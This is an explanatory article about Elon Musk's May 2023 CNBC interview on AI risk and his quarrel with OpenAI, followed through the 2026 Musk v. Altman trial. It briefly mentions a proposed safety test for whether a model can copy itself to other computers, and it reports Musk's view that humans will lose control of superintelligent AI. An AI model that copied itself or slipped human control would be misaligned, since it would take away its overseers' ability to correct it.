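# Elon Musk's CNBC Interview with David Faber on AI, May 2023

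## The interview and its setting

On 16 May 2023 Elon Musk gave a live television interview to David Faber of CNBC, an American business-news channel, at Tesla's car factory in Austin, Texas. Most of it concerned Tesla, the electric-car company Musk runs, and Twitter, the social network he had bought the year before. Towards the end he discussed artificial intelligence (AI), including the danger he saw in it, an open letter he had signed asking AI laboratories to pause, and an AI company he was starting. He also complained about OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, which he had helped to found. He later sued OpenAI over this complaint, and the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026 produced evidence about several of his statements to Faber.

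Musk was then chief executive of Tesla, Twitter and the rocket company SpaceX, though he had just chosen Linda Yaccarino, an advertising executive from CNBC's parent company NBCUniversal, to take over at Twitter. ABC News' *From rockets to brain implants* (2026) later described him as the world's richest man and the first trillionaire. Faber co-anchors CNBC's "Squawk on the Street".

CNBC (2023) announced the interview on the day it took place, for 6pm Eastern time (5pm in Austin). Musk also broadcast it on Twitter Spaces, Twitter's live-audio service. The two men sat in a meeting room overlooking the end of the production line. Musk said he had no office at the factory and liked the room because he could see whether cars were moving. He had come almost directly from Tesla's annual shareholder meeting, and a board meeting was due to follow. The conversation lasted about an hour, according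 to CNBC's round-up, *Elon Musk talks Tesla, Twitter, and why he tweets freely* (Rosoff and Kolodny, 2023).

The interview began with Tesla, covering whether the company would start to advertise, how it sets prices, when its cars would drive themselves, and how much American battery subsidies were worth to it. Faber then asked about China and the chance of a move against Taiwan. Next, they discussed Twitter's finances, new chief executive and job cuts, and Musk's view that working from home is "morally wrong" when factory workers cannot do it. They then spoke at length about free speech, including the 2020 election and Musk's tweets about the financier George Soros and a mass shooting in Allen, Texas. AI was the last topic. The section that begins with Faber's question "Can we talk about AI now?" makes up about a quarter of the transcript, or about 18% without its opening exchange on Twitter's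 account checks and banking plans.

### AI in the spring of 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The program answers typed questions in fluent prose, using a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict a likely continuation. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published what became known as the pause letter. Musk and the other signatories asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months.

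OpenAI had changed considerably since its founding as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk resigned from its board in 2018, and the shift towards profit came the following year, as Berger (2023) recounted in the Fortune article *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT, saying he's a 'huge idiot'*. OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn only a limited return. Microsoft invested in it in 2019, 2021 and January 2023, the last time in a multiyear deal worth billions of dollars. In May 2023 the nonprofit still formally headed the whole structure, a fact both Faber and Musk omitted when they spoke of OpenAI as having simply become a for-profit.

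### Altman before the Senate

Eight hours before the interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified before a Senate subcommittee in Washington. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the printed record of the hearing. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, also testified. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a recording in which AI software imitated his voice, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

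Faber used the hearing to turn the conversation to AI. He quoted Altman as telling senators that "AI's ability to manipulate interactive disinformation" was a significant area of concern. Altman's actual answer was clearer. Senator Josh Hawley had asked him about research that used language models to predict how groups of people would answer opinion surveys, and whether campaigns or foreign governments might use such predictions to steer voters. Altman replied that one of his greatest concerns was the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade people, and to supply them individually with "interactive disinformation". He thought some regulation in this area would be wise.

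Regulation took up much of the hearing. When Senator John Kennedy pressed Altman for specific proposals, Altman asked for a new government agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted a fixed set of safety tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself to other computers, and audits by independent experts. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for drugs. Montgomery opposed a new agency and favoured rules on particular uses of AI. Faber did not ask Musk about any of these proposals that evening.

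Hawley had also brought up the pause letter, naming Musk as one of those behind it. Marcus, who had signed it too, said that it covered only systems like GPT-5, not other research. Altman told Hawley that "the frame of the letter is wrong" and that what mattered was whether a model passed audits and safety standards. He also said he did not know what would happen when the six-month pause ended. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Altman, whose laboratory had the best-known model, had therefore already rejected the pause under oath when Faber asked Musk about it.

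Marcus made a complaint about OpenAI's history close to the one Musk would make on television. He read out the company's early promise to work for humanity without any need to generate a financial return, and said that seven years later it was "largely beholden to Microsoft". Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the written statement that OpenAI's website dates to 22 June, said instead that Microsoft had no seat on the board and did not control the company. Altman also acknowledged that Microsoft was the only outside party to which OpenAI gave the weights of its most powerful models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it.

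### How the time ran out

Well before they discussed AI, Faber said he still wanted to get to it and asked how long he had. Musk thought his board was meeting at "six or so", an hour after the broadcast began by Austin time, and agreed to another 20 minutes. They spent part of that time on free speech, the 2020 election and the tweets. In response to the point about disinformation in the first AI question, Musk returned to Twitter and described how he meant to keep out fake accounts. He argued that an operator who needed a million phone numbers and credit cards, and had to pay about eight dollars a month for each account, could not avoid leaving a trail.

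Faber next asked Musk, "what percentage do you give the chance that it will destroy humanity?" Musk answered without giving a percentage, and Faber moved on to the pause letter instead of asking again. Musk declined to discuss the new company, X.AI, saying "We don't have enough time and nor is this the moment", and promised a launch event. Lack of time was only part of the reason, since he went straight on to talk at some length about Tesla's self-driving software and why he thought it was far ahead of Google's.

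Faber then said he was being told that time was short, and asked for five more minutes. Musk made nearly all his comments about OpenAI in those minutes, covering his money, his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, the choice of name, the hiring of scientists, the turn to profit and Microsoft's role. There was little time for follow-up questions. When Faber asked whether he had taken any action over OpenAI's turn to profit, such as suing, Musk compared it to a rainforest charity becoming a lumber company and wondered aloud whether that was legal, but never said whether he had acted. Asked whether he should have got some control in return for his donations, he called himself "a huge idiot" and moved on. His last claim about OpenAI was that Microsoft could cut it off at any point. Faber didn't challenge this, saying instead that they had to wrap up, and then asked a final question about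 what careers their children should choose.

In the interview, Musk said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would probably bring abundance but might destroy humanity. He also said that AI able to do everyone's job would make it hard to find meaning in work. He had known that the call for a pause would fail, he said, and had signed it for the record. He claimed that Tesla led the world in AI for physical tasks, would have its own "ChatGPT moment" by the end of 2024, and would beat OpenAI at language models if the two companies swapped jobs. He said that OpenAI existed because he had given it around $50 million, named it and recruited its key scientist, Ilya Sutskever. He had done this to counter Google, where, he said, Larry Page cared too little about safety and had called him a speciesist, someone who favours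 their own species. By Musk's account, OpenAI was meant to be an open-source nonprofit, publishing its software for anyone to use, but had become the opposite, perhaps unlawfully. He also said that Microsoft, which had rights to OpenAI's software and model weights, might have more control than OpenAI's leaders realised.

### Press coverage

Musk's most widely reported remark was about voicing his opinions, not about AI. Faber had asked why he shared views that might put off Tesla's customers and Twitter's advertisers. Musk recalled a scene from the film *The Princess Bride* in which a man seeking revenge refuses money and power, then said that he would say what he wanted, and if that lost him money, "so be it". The news agency AFP led with the remark in a story that The Jakarta Post ran as *Musk says will tweet thoughts regardless of business blowback* (2023). The Washington Times (2023)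 also led with it, while Salon's *Elon Musk defends Soros attack, rejects white supremacy claims* (2023) reported it alongside the Soros tweets. Hetzner (2023) based a whole article on it, *Has Elon Musk become a risk to his own investors?* The Daily Beast picked out several odd moments and called the interview "chummy", and Fortune (2023) ran a separate piece on Musk's admission that Twitter had dismissed some people it should have kept.

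The reporters who covered AI wrote mainly about Musk's claim to be the reason OpenAI exists. CNBC put the claim in the headline of *Elon Musk Claims He's the Reason ChatGPT-Owner OpenAI Exists* (2023), which also reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, strongly denied that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Berger reported the same claim and quoted Musk at greater length. Rosoff and Kolodny put OpenAI seventh of eight subjects in CNBC's general round-up. None of these three pieces reports Musk's answer on whether AI could destroy humanity.

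Some of the coverage also went further than Musk had. CNBC reported him as suggesting that OpenAI did too little to make AI safe, but in the transcript he accused Page of carelessness about safety and criticized OpenAI for its change of form and its dependence on Microsoft. Berger wrote that Musk did not believe companies should profit from AI at all, but Musk said only that the profit motive "can be potentially dangerous".

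### The transcript

The fullest record in print is the transcript that CNBC (2023) published after the broadcast and labelled "unofficial". It reads like a quick transcription of fast speech. In it, Faber says that AI "will only approve", where he plainly meant "improve". Musk, describing how seldom a Tesla needs its driver to step in, says that "a human dimension is extremely rare". The word was probably "intervention", since he speaks of driving with "no interventions" moments later. Page's insult appears as "specist", which CNBC's reporters spelled "species-ist".

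Such slips are easy to correct, but one affects what Musk was accusing Page of. The transcript has Page "not concerned about the nature of AI", but Berger printed "danger" instead of "nature". Her reading fits the rest of the passage better, since Musk had just described urging Page to be careful about the danger of AI. The transcript also omits silences. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says if his tweets lose his firms money* counted 11 seconds before the answer about losing money, but in the transcript Musk seems to reply at once. The transcript is good enough for the gist of what he said, but anyone quoting a sentence that depends on one word should check it against the video, which CNBC posted in clips on its website. They should also check the date, because Faber interviewed Musk again in May 2025. Musk Watch reported that in the later interview Musk declined to rule out a merger between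 Tesla and his AI company.

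## What Musk said about the danger of AI

Musk did not give a percentage when Faber asked for one. He replied that people call the arrival of AGI a "singularity" because it is so hard to predict what happens afterwards. In CNBC's transcript, he describes AI as "very much a double-edged sword". He said there was "a strong probability" that it would make life much better and bring an age of abundance, and "some chance that it goes wrong and destroys humanity". He hoped that chance was small, "but it's not zero", and he wanted to take any action people could think of to reduce it.

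Those words fit almost any estimate of the risk, whether one in a thousand or one in five. Musk also didn't say how AI would destroy humanity, whether by acting on its own or because people misused it. He had once been more specific. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded him that about ten years earlier he had named rapid self-improvement by AI systems as what terrified him most.

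The worries Musk did explain to Faber were narrower. He worried that AI could flood social networks with fake accounts and take away people's reasons to work, and that a single company could end up controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

### Fake accounts at eight dollars a month

Faber asked about disinformation, including AI that might imitate his voice or Musk's. Musk said this was already "happening big time", but the remedy he described was for fake accounts. He said the latest AI could pass basically every test of whether a user was human. Twitter was therefore asking users for a phone number from a reputable carrier, a credit card and a small monthly payment. Phone and card companies run their own security checks, which add to Twitter's.

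Musk gave the example of an operator who wants a million accounts to make an opinion look widely held. At eight dollars a month each, they would cost $8 million a month, or $96 million a year. A government could afford that, so the fee alone would not stop the most serious attackers. Finding a million phone numbers and a million cards with no visible pattern linking them, such as a block of numbers from one carrier, would be harder, and Musk called it "impossible".

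Musk may be right about a million accounts, but a thousand would cost only $8,000 a month, and the operator would have far fewer cards to disguise. Altman had told senators earlier that day that he feared AI that persuades people individually, which may not take many accounts. Payment also shows only that somebody paid, not who or what writes the posts. A genuine customer could still publish a cloned voice, which was the case Faber had raised.

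### Work without a purpose

Faber's last question was what Musk told his children about careers, because one of Faber's own would soon start work and he did not know what to recommend. Musk said he would tell them to follow their hearts and be as useful as possible to the rest of society. He then imagined AI as a "magic genie" that could grant any request, and asked how people would find meaning in life, even if that went well, once AI did their jobs better than they could. He said he had given up time with friends and family to build his companies, and was not sure this made sense if AI would eventually do all that work. He found thinking about it too hard "dispiriting and demotivating", and said he kept going through "deliberate suspension of disbelief".

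This problem arises in the future of abundance that Musk considers likely, so reducing the risk of catastrophe would not solve it. He has kept returning to the problem. In November 2023 he predicted a future in which "no job is needed" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). Fortune (2026) quoted him in January 2026 asking whether people would really want a world that gave them everything, "because it means that your job won't matter". By July he was proposing that governments "issue people cheques", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Cheques could replace wages but would not supply the sense of purpose he had discussed with Faber.

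### Larry Page and the case for a rival

Musk asked who would control an "almost godlike intelligence" while discussing OpenAI and Microsoft, but he explained the worry most fully in his story about Larry Page. The two had been close friends, and when Musk stayed at Page's house they talked about AI long into the evening. Musk said he constantly urged Page to be careful, but Page was "quite cavalier". Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and Musk estimated that Google employed three quarters of the world's AI talent. It also had plenty of money and computers. Musk called this a "unipolar world" for AI, and the man who controlled it did not seem to care about safety. The "final straw" was Page calling him a speciesist for preferring human consciousness to machine consciousness, a label Musk accepted. He decided that Google needed an opposite, and this led to OpenAI.

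The insult is weaker evidence of carelessness than Musk made it out to be. Someone could believe that a conscious machine would matter as much as a person, yet still see AI as dangerous and take great care in building it. The insult is more troubling if the danger is that machines displace people, because someone who valued both equally might not count that as a loss.

Musk told a simpler version of the story under oath on 28 April 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported that Musk placed the quarrel at a meeting in 2015, where Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk had described Page's remark as the last straw in 2023, but now presented it as the whole cause: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'" He also attributed a larger share of the talent to Google than he had in 2023, saying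 that it had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to an Associated Press report carried in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

Max Tegmark, a physicist and friend of Musk's who later asked him to sign the pause letter, also described the quarrel in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, where Page calls Musk a "specieist" during an argument about digital life. Tegmark is hardly neutral, but the book came out before Musk fell out with OpenAI, so Musk did not invent the story for his lawsuit. Page was not a party to that lawsuit, and Musk's versions give little of Page's reasoning beyond his prediction of utopia.

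### The race objection

Even if every detail is true, the story supports founding a rival only if a rival makes AI safer. A rival reduces one company's control, but it also gives both companies a reason to hurry, since each may fear what the other would do with AGI if it got there first. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, said at the trial that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, which is a reason to fear a monopoly. He also said, according to Wang's page, that the "winner take all" struggle was a threat to humanity.

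Musk had heard the objection years before he spoke to Faber. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, a Bay Area television station's log of the trial, quotes testimony given on 13 May 2026 by Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist. Achiam described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained why he was leaving OpenAI. Musk planned to pursue AGI elsewhere, and Achiam thought he "wanted to race towards AGI" because he feared someone else would get it and do the wrong thing with it. Achiam told him in front of the staff that this was unsafe. Musk became defensive and, after a tense exchange, "snapped and called me a jackass". Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic, later gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

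Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a compatible account of the meeting. He recalled Musk saying that he would not work on safety and that the most important thing was to catch up. Brockman said Musk saw no point in safety work "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not". Both witnesses had reasons to make Musk look bad. Brockman was a defendant with a stake worth nearly $30 billion, and Achiam said under cross-examination that his was worth more than $50 million. But their accounts fit what Musk has said about why he wanted a counterweight to Google.

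The line about sheep and wolves, if Musk said it, is a real answer to Achiam. Even a careful laboratory that falls far behind has little influence over how the leader behaves. But every laboratory can reason the same way about whichever competitor it trusts least, and then all of them put off safety until they are ahead. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noticed something similar about Musk's later conduct, remarking out of the jury's hearing that "despite these risks" he was building a company "in the exact same space".

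By July 2026 Musk had conceded much of this. He told The Economist that founding OpenAI, which some employees later left to found Anthropic, had "really accelerated AI", though he had not meant it to. But he did not conclude that founding OpenAI had been a mistake. He said "all roads" seemed to lead to faster AI, so he could be sad about it or join in.

### Musk's estimates since 2023

About a week after the CNBC interview, Musk said of AI that there was "a non-zero chance of it going Terminator" (Fortune, 2023). On 13 September 2023 he attended a closed Senate forum on AI with more than 20 other leaders from technology and civil society. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) cites a person in the room who said Musk warned of risks to civilization. Musk wanted senators to worry less about self-driving cars and more about "deeper AI" running in data centers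 big enough to see from space.

*Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, when he was raising billions of dollars for xAI. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, includes two more estimates from early 2025. In February he thought a good outcome was about 80% likely, with "only 20% chance of annihilation". When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in March how real the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity was, he answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes him at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model that July, when he said AI would "most likely" be good for humanity and that he wanted to be there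 to see it even if it was not.

In 2026 he spoke more about losing control of AI. ControlAI quotes him as saying in February that it would be "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves. When he testified on 30 April, his own lawyer asked him for the worst case, and he said "that AI kills everyone". The judge told him not to make such statements again.

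In *Elon Musk on AI*, an interview The Economist published on 23 July 2026, Minton Beddoes pressed Musk harder than Faber had. She reminded him of his 10% to 20% estimate and asked whether he had changed his view. "It's not zero," he said, much as he had in 2023. When she asked again about the figure, he talked about the heat death of the universe. The website CEOInterviews.AI wrote in a summary of its transcript that Musk maintained the estimate, but only Minton Beddoes mentions the number in the interview. Musk did say that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years. He argued that AI would be further above people than people are above chimpanzees, and that it was hard to imagine the chimpanzees in charge.

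In September, when asked about fears that AI could end humanity, Musk joked that everyone will die one day anyway, according to Topçu (2026), in *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması*. On 15 September, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he mocked people at OpenAI and Anthropic for announcing a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then asking investors how many shares they wanted. *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻 [The Paper], 2026) covered the speech and noted that Altman had ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. Eight days later, Musk gave a 10% figure himself, telling China's state broadcaster that a good future was 90% likely and that there was a 10% risk of AI replacing people. The interview was printed in Chinese by 陈 (2026), in *央视财经专访埃隆·马斯克，完整视频来了！*. By the time of that interview, SpaceX, which owned xAI, had sold shares to the public.

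The drop from 20% to 10% does not show that Musk's estimate fell, because the percentages describe different events. AI could "go bad" without annihilating anyone, and "replacing" people might mean less than killing them. He had also given Cruz both numbers at once. It is also unclear whether his estimate rose after 2023. A 10% to 20% chance of human extinction is not small, but he had told Faber only that he hoped the chance was small. The evidence suggests that his view of the size of the risk has stayed roughly the same and that his wording has varied with the occasion.

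His attitude to the risk has changed more. In 2023 he wanted to take every action anyone could think of to reduce it. In July 2026 he still thought people should try to make a bad outcome less likely, but his philosophy was "enjoy the ride", and he said "we probably shouldn't press" a stop button. The Economist said this optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". He was already talking about humans losing control about a decade earlier, when, as Minton Beddoes recalled, he said people would at best be AI's pet Labradors.

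That belief is hard to reconcile with the story about Page. If nobody can control a superintelligence, breaking Google's monopoly could at most affect the machine's initial values, not who controlled it. Musk now says that AI should above all seek the truth and be curious, and that such an AI would probably look after humanity. He gave his own "biological neural net" as the basis for this view.

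## What Musk said about OpenAI, and what the court record shows

Faber introduced OpenAI by describing Musk as one of its big early contributors. Musk replied, "I am the reason OpenAI exists." When Faber later said Musk had helped create it, Musk answered, "More than helped. It wouldn't exist without me." His quarrel with Page had given him the motive to start it.

He made the same claim in court in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he told the jury he had contributed his reputation and ideas as well as cash, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

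### The founding, the name and Sutskever

Emails that the two sides have since made public show that Altman approached Musk first. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that if anyone was going to develop advanced AI, it should be someone other than Google. He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. By November the founders were drafting an announcement and planning to raise $100 million. Musk told them this sum would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion instead, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide.

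That promise is the best evidence for Musk's claim, since a laboratory with a tenth of the funding might have struggled to hire anyone from Google. But Altman could say just as fairly that OpenAI would not exist without him, and Musk was probably one of several people who were essential to it.

Musk said that "OpenAI" refers to open source. OpenAI's founding certificate of December 2015 partly supports him. It committed the nonprofit to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", though "when applicable" left OpenAI a lot of discretion. In January 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing for the time being,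 partly because it helped with hiring. Musk answered "Yup." He may not have been agreeing to every line of the email, but Sutskever had warned him about secrecy within weeks of the launch, and he did not object.

Musk called Sutskever's arrival "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success. He said that Sutskever changed his mind several times, agreeing to join, being talked out of it and then agreeing again when Musk persuaded him. CNBC's transcript omits who talked Sutskever out of joining, but it was presumably someone at Google, where he worked. Musk's account is consistent with an email Altman sent him on the day of the launch, warning that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers".

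While Musk was on OpenAI's board, he helped Tesla hire one of OpenAI's scientists, Andrej Karpathy. He also told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with Neuralink approaching OpenAI's staff. Asked about this at the trial, he said people should be able to work where they want.

### The money

Musk told Faber that he was not sure exactly how much he had given, and the figures for his support have varied widely.

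| Date | Occasion | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI's launch | Up to $1 billion, as a pledge |
| March 2023 | Musk's post on Twitter | About $100 million |
| 16 May 2023 | Interview with Faber | "On the order of $50 million" |
| 29 April 2026 | Musk's testimony | $38 million |

Bloomberg describes the $1 billion as Musk's own commitment, but the launch announcement attributed it to a group of donors that also included Altman, Brockman and the investor Peter Thiel. People treat the pledge as Musk's because he privately promised to make up any shortfall, though he paid less than 4% of the $1 billion.

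Musk's answer to Faber was about a third too high, which is forgivable in a live interview, since he had said he was unsure. His post two months earlier is harder to excuse because it put his donations at more than two and a half times the real sum. He gave the correct figure only after OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had repeatedly asked whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion and the judge had told him to answer. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he said. OpenAI has said the nonprofit raised more than $90 million from other donors, so Musk supplied less than a third of its donations.

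Musk testified that he grew concerned about OpenAI's direction around 2017 and lost trust in the team. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that Musk "had abandoned us, not come through on his promises" and had put the company in a very difficult place.

### The rainforest and the lumber company

Musk's main complaint was that OpenAI, a nonprofit meant to share its software, had become a company that kept it secret and sold it. He compared this to donating money to save the Amazon rainforest and finding that it had funded a lumber company. He asked why, if this was legal, everyone didn't start a company as a nonprofit and later move the intellectual property into a business.

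American law generally lets a charity own a business, but the charity's assets must keep serving its purpose, so its founders cannot take them for themselves. Musk was therefore asking a reasonable question, but his comparison assumes the answer. A lumber company destroys what the charity was set up to protect, whereas OpenAI's stated purpose was to develop AI that benefits humanity, and selling AI might help or hinder that. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind and that Musk's donations had no conditions attached. A fairer comparison might be a rainforest charity that sells some timber to pay its rangers. The questions would then be how much it cuts and who keeps the money. Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion helped Musk's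 case on the second question.

In 2017, Musk and OpenAI's other founders discussed adding a for-profit subsidiary to pay for research. Bloomberg reports that Musk would have had a majority interest and almost complete control. He would have appointed four members of a 12-seat board, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one seat each, so he would have had four of the seven votes while only the founders' seats were filled. Musk testified that he expected his share to shrink quickly as other investors joined.

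Sutskever, whom Musk had worked so hard to recruit, objected. In September 2017 he wrote to Musk, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk replied angrily, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," in an email quoted by Fortune (2025). He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was just "being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up.

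Both sides could use that email. Musk was insisting on a nonprofit six years before he complained to Faber, so he did not invent the principle after ChatGPT succeeded. But he insisted on it only after his partners balked at giving him control. The email also shows that he already suspected them of using his donations to start a business, which would matter when a jury had to decide how long he had known.

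He said at the trial that he had never opposed a for-profit arm, only one that overtook the charity. He said that turning a nonprofit into a business was "having your cake and eating it too". That position is consistent, but the 2017 plan does not fit it well, since he would have owned most of the new company. His next suggestion does not fit it well either. In early 2018 he told the founders that OpenAI's only hope of matching Google was to attach itself to Tesla, a for-profit company that he ran. They refused, and he left the board that February.

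### Microsoft's rights

Musk worried about Microsoft's control of OpenAI because of the rights that came with its investment. He said those rights covered all the software, the model weights and everything needed to run the models. He also claimed that Microsoft could cut OpenAI off at any point.

Nadella had told CNBC the same day that the idea that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was "factually not correct", and that Microsoft had a noncontrolling interest in a company that answered to a nonprofit board. That was accurate, but it did not contradict what Musk said about the rights, and Altman's written statement to the Senate supported Musk's claim about the weights.

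Those rights do not support Musk's claim that Microsoft could cut OpenAI off. A copy of the models would let Microsoft carry on without OpenAI, but it would not stop OpenAI from running its own copy. Any power to do that would have come from Microsoft's data centres, which OpenAI depended on for computing and Musk did not mention.

Six months later the board fired Altman with almost no warning to Microsoft, which suggests that Nadella was right about formal control. But Nadella promptly offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had fired him, lost their seats. That week Nadella said in an interview that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue the work. Musk overstated what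 Microsoft could do to OpenAI, but he was right that Microsoft had more influence than its lack of a board seat implied.

The firing also helped bring about the change Musk objected to. Fortune reported that the firing alarmed investors, who told Altman they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to put their money at risk again. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new for-profit company and kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, while the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board.

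Musk also sued Microsoft, accusing it of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. In January 2026 the judge allowed that claim to go to trial but rejected his claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury never decided whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI, because its finding on the deadline made the question unnecessary.

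### The lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, nine months after he spoke to Faber. He filed the suit in a California state court, accusing OpenAI and Altman of breach of contract, and withdrew it that June. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* wrongly dates this suit to February 2023, before the interview.

Musk filed the federal case, Musk v. Altman, on 5 August 2024. In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on, because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial (Fortune, 2025). That October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide the main claims without a trial. She declined because, according to the Daily Journal, Musk had offered a different timeline that put his claims within the legal deadline, and a trial was needed to decide which timeline was true.

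Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He accused them of breach of charitable trust, for diverting assets given for a charitable purpose, and of unjust enrichment, for unfairly keeping gains. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring, and order up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit. The jury was advisory, and Fortune (2026) noted beforehand that the judge would make the final decision.

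On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge immediately adopted their finding and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The verdict form shows that jurors answered only questions about the deadline. Musk nevertheless wrote on X (formerly Twitter) that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that only the date was in dispute. Savitt wrongly said the jury had found both that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts" and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit.

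### When Musk knew

The statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, generally runs from when a person knew of the harm or should have discovered it. The technology site devtake gives three cut-off dates. Two of them, 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022, fall exactly three and two years before Musk filed the federal case. The third, 14 November 2021, falls three years before he added Microsoft to the case in November 2024. A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known of the harm before its cut-off date.

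The interview took place after all three dates. It shows that by May 2023 Musk believed OpenAI had become the opposite of what he had paid for and might have broken the law, but it doesn't show when he began to believe this. If he had only just realised it, his August 2024 lawsuit would still have been filed in time.

Older evidence is more damaging to him. The 2017 emails show his suspicions, and OpenAI announced its capped-profit company publicly in 2019. In September 2020, after Microsoft got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk tweeted that this seemed "the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The tweet is close to what he told Faber, and he posted it almost a year before the earliest cut-off.

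Musk answered that suspecting a wrong is different from suffering one. He testified that he put off suing because he believed Altman's reassurances, and compared his position to thinking someone might steal your car, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. By his account, the decisive event was Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The argument isn't absurd, since a small capped-profit subsidiary in 2019 departed much less from the original plan than the company OpenAI later became. But the 2020 tweet makes it hard to believe he thought all was well until 2023.

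### The appeal and the other cases

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would take it to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder reported only this announcement, although its headline describes him as already appealing. No public report of a filed appeal has followed. The delay may be because a federal appeal usually has to wait for a final judgment, and some claims in the case had not reached one in July.

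Musk's prospects on appeal look poor. According to DW, the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his suit was a question of fact. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such rulings could be appealed only in very rare circumstances.

The unresolved claims accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking competition law. On 1 July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a senior judge from Alabama to mediate them, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Nine days later Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider the claims, though Gonzalez Rogers was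 sceptical. She had said after the trial that there was "a lot of competition" in the industry.

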